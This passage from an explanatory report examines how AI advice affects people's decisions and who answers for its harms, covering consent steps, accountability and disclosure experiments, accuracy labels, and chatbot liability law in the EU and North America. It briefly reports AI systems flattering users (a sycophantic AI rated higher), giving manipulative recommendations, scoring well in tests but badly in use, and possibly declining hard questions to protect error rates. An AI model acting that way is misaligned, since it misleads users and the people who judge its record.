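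Changing the advice itself worked better in a similar setting. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system gave information instead of advice, by only flagging a description of the case, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without AI. But a flag with so little influence would presumably also do little good when the AI is right.

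Enforced reflection didn't help in the *AI Watchdog* experiment either. Users who had to write a response to each warning accepted 63.0% of the manipulative recommendations, a rate not significantly different from those with no warning or a plain one. *Who Does What?*, an analysis of the roles people give to language models, notes that some studies have found that enforced reflection increases automation bias, and mentions physicians' fatigue with constant alerts as a related problem.

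### Who bears the cost

A forced wait takes up the user's time, and the friction can also lead users to reject good advice. The company loses out only if users leave, so it has a strong reason to remove the friction whether or not it helps. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher, Riva, who expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate such steps but consumers to abandon products that demand effort. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but it fits participants' ratings.

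An enforced wait can also burden different people from those it protects. A hospital that makes its doctors wait before they see an AI's suggestion uses their time to protect patients, who would probably approve. When a chatbot makes a worried parent wait at night, the delay affects the parent and may also affect a sick child, so advice to call an ambulance should appear without any forcing step.

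### What developers ask of their chatbots

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how they intend their models to behave, and these rules lean against blanket disclaimers. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. It wants the model to express doubt when this should affect what the user does, generally in ordinary words instead of percentages. On medical, legal and financial questions, it asks for short disclaimers and a referral to a professional where appropriate. The model can point out that a plan seems unwise, but should respect the user's final decision.

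Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should convey exactly as much confidence as it has. The constitution lists needless caveats and unrequested moralising among the faults of an overcautious assistant. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Anthropic also considers reliance on Claude acceptable when the user would endorse it on reflection, which is close to consent after the fact.

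Both sets of rules would permit a consent step for a serious decision, but neither requires a chatbot to check that the user has understood. In practice, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave almost no disclaimers. This is consistent with the companies' dislike of caveats, though Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine what caused the decline in disclaimers. The goal of matching wording to real doubt seems further off, since GPT-5's ordinary wording didn't indicate whether its answers to hard factual questions were right.

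### A consent step for the preventive medicine

In the running example, a chatbot could combine the more promising parts of these designs by waiting to give its recommendation about the medicine until the user has said how much the side effect matters to them.

| What the chatbot does | Element of consent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Of 1,000 people like you, 100 will have a heart attack in ten years without this medicine and 70 with it. The medicine gives 50 a side effect." | Disclosure | Tested in medicine: decision aids improve knowledge of the odds |
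| "I'm 80% confident that you're in the group it helps. A test could tell us." | Disclosure | Partly tested: people respond to stated confidence, but the 80% may be wrong |
| "How would you explain those numbers to a friend?" It corrects any mistake. | Understanding | Tested with clinicians, only proposed for chatbots |
| "Would you accept 50 people getting the side effect to prevent 30 heart attacks? What about 24?" | Understanding, and a view of one's own | Deciding first: tested, with mixed results. This question: only proposed |
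| It recommends what fits the answers, and offers the test, a talk with a pharmacist, or time to think. | Voluntariness and authorisation | Only proposed |

A user with an *h* of 0.7 would answer no to both questions, so the chatbot would no longer recommend a medicine that this user should decline. Nobody has tried the whole sequence, and people may answer the fourth question carelessly.

Users may also give up halfway through the step. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 users have an *h* of 0.3 and 200 have an *h* of 0.7, that no test is available, and that all of them would accept a bare recommendation. At best, the step leads all 200 to decline, which saves them the equivalent of 2.2 heart attacks. The medicine would save the 800 the equivalent of 7.2 heart attacks, but those who abandon the conversation and never take it lose their share of that benefit. The step therefore does more good than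 harm only if fewer than about 31% of the 800 give up (2.2 / 7.2). If the users were split evenly between the two groups, the bare recommendation would do more harm than good, and the step would be worth having even if everyone gave up. A developer can use its logs to count the people who leave, but would have to ask them to learn how they divide between the two groups.

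## Holding the advisor to account

In a consent step, the user has to read, think and answer questions. Accountability instead makes the advisor answerable for what it recommends. An advisor can be held to account by having to give reasons that others can question, by having a record that others can inspect, by losing reputation or customers when it advises badly, and by paying for harm.

### Who can answer for an AI system's advice

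An AI system can be held to account only in part. It can give reasons when asked, though these may not describe how it reached its answer. It has a track record only if somebody tests it and publishes the results. It has no money or professional licence to lose, and nobody can sue it. Any lost business or cost of compensation therefore falls on the developer that built the model, the deployer (the company that offers it to the public, such as an airline with a chatbot on its website), or a professional who uses it.

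The person who must answer for the advice may be unable to explain it. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) imagines a radiologist whose software gives a lump in a patient's lung an 87% chance of being cancer. The patient asks why the software gave that figure. The radiologist has the percentage and a heat map of the areas the software relied on, and neither answers the question.

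### Does accountability improve judgement?

Making people answerable doesn't reliably make them think better. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed the experiments and found that careful, self-critical thinking was most likely under fairly narrow conditions. People had to learn, before they formed an opinion, that they would be accountable to an audience whose views they didn't know. That audience had to be well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to ask for their reasons, and more concerned with how they reached their judgement (process accountability) than with whether the result was good (outcome accountability).

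People who know what their audience wants to hear may say it. In a simulated meeting described in *Do the Right Thing*, accountability sometimes led advertising agency staff to stress information that their colleagues or clients would accept, rather than the most accurate information. Users' ratings could have a similar effect on chatbots, since people rated the sycophantic AI described earlier more highly than the franker one.

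The preference for process accountability may not extend to difficult predictions. In three experiments reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), process accountability improved judgement more than outcome accountability did, but only on relatively simple tasks. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested both kinds in a ten-month forecasting tournament, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to answer for the accuracy of their forecasts, the quality of their reasoning, or both. One of the 137 questions was whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

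The researchers averaged the forecasts in each group and scored them on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who always answered 50% to a yes-or-no question would score 0.5. The group accountable for accuracy scored 0.28, the group accountable for reasoning 0.33, and the group accountable for both 0.30. But the reasoning group's written explanations did more to improve other people's forecasts, which matters for an advisor whose job includes explaining.

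A separate group with no accountability did much worse, at 0.41. That gap is weaker evidence, because these forecasters also received no feedback and were not randomly assigned in the same way as the others. The study also used only one possible version of the process score, and half of that score came from counts of behaviour, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they cited.

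Holding advisors accountable for outcomes works well for forecasters because they soon learn whether they were right. It works poorly for a single piece of medical advice, since the advice to take a preventive medicine may have been excellent even if the patient then has a heart attack. But a company can check its chatbot's answers to thousands of medical questions, where bad luck mostly averages out. It would make sense to judge the company by its overall results and a doctor's advice to one patient by the reasoning behind it.

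### Disclosing a conflict of interest

An advisor has a conflict of interest when it gains from advice that may not serve the person receiving it. The usual remedy is to make the advisor disclose the conflict, so that people can discount the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can leave people worse off.

The details appear in a dissertation of the same title (Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*). In the experiment, 147 students acted as advisors or estimators. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from a metre away and earned more for an accurate estimate of its value. Advisors could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Some advisors earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. For half of the advisors paid for high guesses, a note under the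 advice disclosed how they were paid. The six jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Advisor paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's own estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's final estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

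Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00. Estimators who read the note moved only about $2.50 further away from the advice, and that difference could have been due to chance. The average estimate after disclosure looks almost perfect because most people undervalued the coins, so inflated advice happened to push them towards the truth. Errors grew because individual estimates were more scattered. The fall in estimators' pay just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

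Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisors may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimator to discount what they said, and others because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

A second experiment, with 261 people, fixed some of the first one's weaknesses. Estimators judged the sale prices of four houses, with detailed information and the same advisor for all four. Conflicted advisors gave figures that averaged 24% above the true prices when the conflict was hidden, and 34% above when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, but Cain reports that disclosure affected pay much as it had in the first experiment.

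People discount too little partly because they can't easily ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain also describes a test in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was much too high or too low. Telling them that someone had chosen the suggestion to mislead them, and in which direction, did not detectably change its influence.

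Disclosure can also create social pressure. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments showing that disclosure can lower people's trust in advice while making them feel more obliged to follow it, because refusing would deny the advisor a known benefit. People may feel less of this pressure with a chatbot, since they can close the window without offending anyone.

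A second opinion helps people use the disclosure of a conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that people did discount a conflicted advisor's advice when they also heard from an advisor they knew had no conflict. Someone who learns that a chatbot carries advertisements for the drug it recommends can't easily work out how far to discount the recommendation, but could compare it with the answer from a source without such advertisements.

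### Reputation and sanctions

The advisors in the coin experiment had little to lose by exaggerating. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews later experiments in which advisors faced consequences, and disclosure helped in some of them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisors could gain or lose a reputation, and Church and Kuang found the same when recipients could punish bad advice.

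Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Advisors often knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so advice outside it was plainly a lie. In Church and Kuang's design, the penalty was also certain once the recipient asked for it. Real advisors usually have a plausible excuse and may not realise that they are biased. Cain is defending his own finding, but the objection applies strongly to AI advice, because users often never learn whether it was wrong, or why.

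*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) tested reputation ratings in a setting where lies were not obvious. The 72 participants played repeated rounds in which advisors estimated the value of two jars of coins and clients chose a jar. An advisor earned 75 cents for each client who picked them and 50 cents more if the client then chose a particular jar. Clients rated advisors from one to five stars and saw the average ratings before picking an advisor. They learned the value of the jar they chose but had only a rough idea of the other jar's value.

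When the conflict of interest was hidden, Deck and Tracy found little sign of bias, so the ratings seem to have kept advisors honest. When clients knew about the extra 50 cents, advisors began to favour the jar that earned them the money, and clients didn't fully correct for this. The study is small, appears in a working paper, and conflicts with Koch and Schmidt's result. The results probably differ because reputation works best alongside disclosure when people can tell a biased answer from an honest mistake.

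Published records can also distort behaviour. Deck and Tracy describe conflicting research on public rankings of heart surgeons. One study credited the rankings with reducing deaths, while another found that surgeons chose healthier patients to protect their scores, which left sicker patients worse off. A company judged on its chatbot's error rate could similarly have the chatbot decline hard questions. The published figures should therefore include how often the chatbot declines questions, and what kinds.

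All these experiments tested human advisors, and a language model may not react to a disclosure by exaggerating. But the people who decide how a chatbot presents its sponsors' products could reason that users have been warned.

### Labels in a market for AI systems

People can only reward a good AI advisor with their custom if they can recognise one. Economists call a market where buyers can't tell good products from bad a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a market with 330 people. Each made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews, either answering themselves or delegating to one of ten AI systems. Participants were delegating decisions rather than taking advice, but choosing an advisor poses the same problem.

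Good systems were right 90% of the time, and lemons were designed to be right about 15% of the time. In some groups, each system had an accuracy label. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, which did well in tests and badly in use. The second column below is calculated from the mix of systems in each pool, and the third converts participants' earnings into correct answers.

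| Lemons among the ten systems | Lemons among systems with a high score | Extra right answers per ten decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 in 6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 3 in 4 | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The labels didn't detectably change how often people used the AI systems, but they helped people choose better ones, except when lemons were so common that most systems with a high score were bad. Without labels, people learned little from experience, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. When nine in ten systems were lemons, people with no label or only an accuracy score still delegated about a third of their decisions.

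In another group, a second label revealed which system was good. These participants almost always avoided the lemons, but they delegated only 58% of their decisions, even though the good system was right 90% of the time. An honest and complete record therefore protected people from bad systems but didn't lead them to make full use of a good one. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people held back because of overconfidence, a wish for control or remaining distrust.

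The researchers guaranteed that the labels were accurate, which real buyers can't assume. Erlei and colleagues point out that companies have reason to publish flattering test results and leave out the rest. Tests by an outside body would be more useful if they resembled how people use the system.

### Does a responsible human make people more willing to follow AI?

Patients may accept AI more readily when a doctor remains in charge. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people's reluctance to use medical AI disappeared when it only supported a doctor who made the decision. But in the experiments by Schaffernak described earlier, trust could still fall when the AI suggested a diagnosis, even with a doctor involved.

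These studies can't isolate the effect of accountability, because doctors also contribute skill and attention, and people trust them far more to begin with. Participants in *Is Consent-GPT valid?* rated their trust in their doctors for accurate medical advice at 8.4 out of 10, and their trust in specialised medical AI at 4.1. A better test would give everyone the same advice from the same chatbot, and tell only some of them that a company would pay for mistakes.

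The public tends to hold the doctor responsible when AI contributes to an error. In the US survey *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (Khullar, Casalino and colleagues, 2021), 66% of the public thought the physician should be liable, compared with 57% of physicians. Physicians were more likely than the public to name the company that sold the software (44% vs 33%). A patient who trusts an AI-assisted decision because "the doctor is responsible" may be relying on a doctor who thinks others share the responsibility.

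Promising to compensate people for losses could make them follow advice that is no better than before. Suppose a chatbot's financial advice is right 80% of the time. Following it gains the user $100 when it is right and loses $500 when it is wrong. A user who always follows it loses $20 on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500), so they should not follow it. If the company refunds half of each loss, the user gains $30 on average and should follow it.

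The refund gives users a good reason to accept, so this isn't over-reliance. Refunds cost the company $50 per user, which encourages it to improve the advice or stop giving it. A company whose chatbot is right 95% of the time would pay only $12.50 per user. Choosing to offer a refund is therefore some evidence that a company's advice is good, but if the law required every company to offer one, users couldn't use it to judge which chatbot is better.

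The danger is that people expect a refund that doesn't exist, just as many of the FCA's respondents believed in non-existent remedies. A user who accepts the advice above because they expect a refund still loses $20 on average. Compensation also can't restore someone's health, so a sick person has less reason to be reassured by it.

### Making the user accountable

Accountability can also apply to the person who receives the advice. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They could err by missing a problem because the aid didn't report it, or by following the aid's instruction when more reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors than those who did not.

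The participants in the experiment had other instruments to check, so being more careful could help them catch mistakes. Someone with an unfamiliar rash and no other source of information could be just as careful and still miss a mistake in the advice. That person also already bears the consequences of the decision. The experiment added the prospect of having to justify the decision to somebody else, which a user might imitate by explaining the choice to a friend or pharmacist before acting.

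Professionals who use AI are already accountable for their work, but this doesn't always prevent over-reliance. In 2023, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 fine on the lawyers behind a brief that contained six invented citations. Newspapers around the world reported the case, yet courts have continued to find invented citations in other lawyers' filings.

### Who gets the blame

A warning strongly affects whom people blame. Participants in *Is Consent-GPT valid?* also imagined that the patient had suffered a known complication of carefully performed surgery, and rated from 0 to 100 how justified the patient would be in suing the hospital.

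| Who discussed the risks | Median if the complication had been mentioned | Median if it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 10 | 75 |
| Junior doctor | 10 | 71 |
| AI app | 20 | 81 |

Mentioning the complication lowered support for suing by 61 to 65 points, whoever mentioned it. People were slightly more willing to sue when the AI had led the conversation. One person wrote that if the AI failed to mention the risk, the hospital was at fault for using it. But the complication was nobody's mistake, so the result doesn't show that people would excuse a careless error because a disclaimer had mentioned errors in general.

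Jurors' attitudes could also influence whether doctors follow AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected it. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce how harshly participants judged doctors.

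Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. About 73% of mock jurors sided with the patient when an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with about 56% when the radiologist had used no AI. Fewer sided with the patient when they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

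A doctor who expects jurors to judge them more harshly for overriding the AI has a reason to follow it even when their own judgement is better. Liability can therefore increase over-reliance among the professionals who are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. Telling jurors the AI's error rate is a sensible remedy because it gives them some idea of what the doctor had reason to believe at the time.

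### European law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

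According to the directive's introductory text, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive also doesn't let a company exclude its liability by contract. But courts can reduce compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. A user who tapped "I agree" can therefore still claim, but might receive less if they ignored a clear and specific instruction.

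Many users harmed by bad advice will still have no claim under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. Someone who loses their savings or quits a good job because of a chatbot's advice would have to rely on other law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, which leaves claims based on carelessness to national law.

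Courts have also yet to decide whether wrong advice makes a chatbot defective under the new directive. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise excludes information from its definition of a product. A company could argue that its chatbot's answer is information, like the column. An injured user could reply that the software itself is defective if it regularly produces dangerous answers. The user's argument seems stronger, because the company designs and tests the system that writes each answer.

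The EU's AI Act mostly regulates how companies build and use AI, not who pays for harm. It requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. It sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in medicine, but a general chatbot answering a question about a rash won't necessarily count as one. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a July amendment postponed these stricter duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

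The EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, give patients some grounds to ask why an AI made a recommendation, though narrower ones than Ankolekar's argument suggests. The AI Act's right to an explanation covers only the uses the Act lists, which don't include every medical device. The GDPR's safeguards concern decisions made solely by automated means, and Ankolekar points out that they may not apply when a doctor makes the final decision. Human supervision is meant to protect patients, but it can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation.

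### North American cases and state laws

Companies have not been able to blame the chatbot. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. It also saw no reason why the customer should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website. Since January 2026, a California law (AB 316) has prevented defendants who developed or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

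Warnings helped OpenAI defend a defamation suit, *Walters v OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon established that the claim was false. The case offers less guidance about a frightened patient who believes the chatbot, because it concerned defamation and nobody believed the statement.

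The most serious cases concern suicide. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's death. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, but not those about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the company was liable. The parents of a 16-year-old brought a similar case, *Raine v OpenAI*, in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility and cited the instruction in its terms of use not to rely on its output as the only source of truth. This defence depends on a kind of consent that a teenager in crisis is especially ill-placed to give.

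State legislators have mostly focused on chatbots that act like licensed professionals. Illinois has banned AI from providing therapy since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may use it for some supporting tasks. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional (AB 489), but a chatbot that identifies itself as an AI can still give bad medical advice without breaking this law.

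A New York bill introduced in 2025 (S7263) would go further by making a company liable if its chatbot gave substantive advice that only a licensed professional may lawfully give. Telling users they were talking to an AI would not remove that liability. The rule would protect people who misunderstand what the chatbot is. It might also lead companies to block useful answers for people who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer, including those who understand the risk and would still choose to ask.
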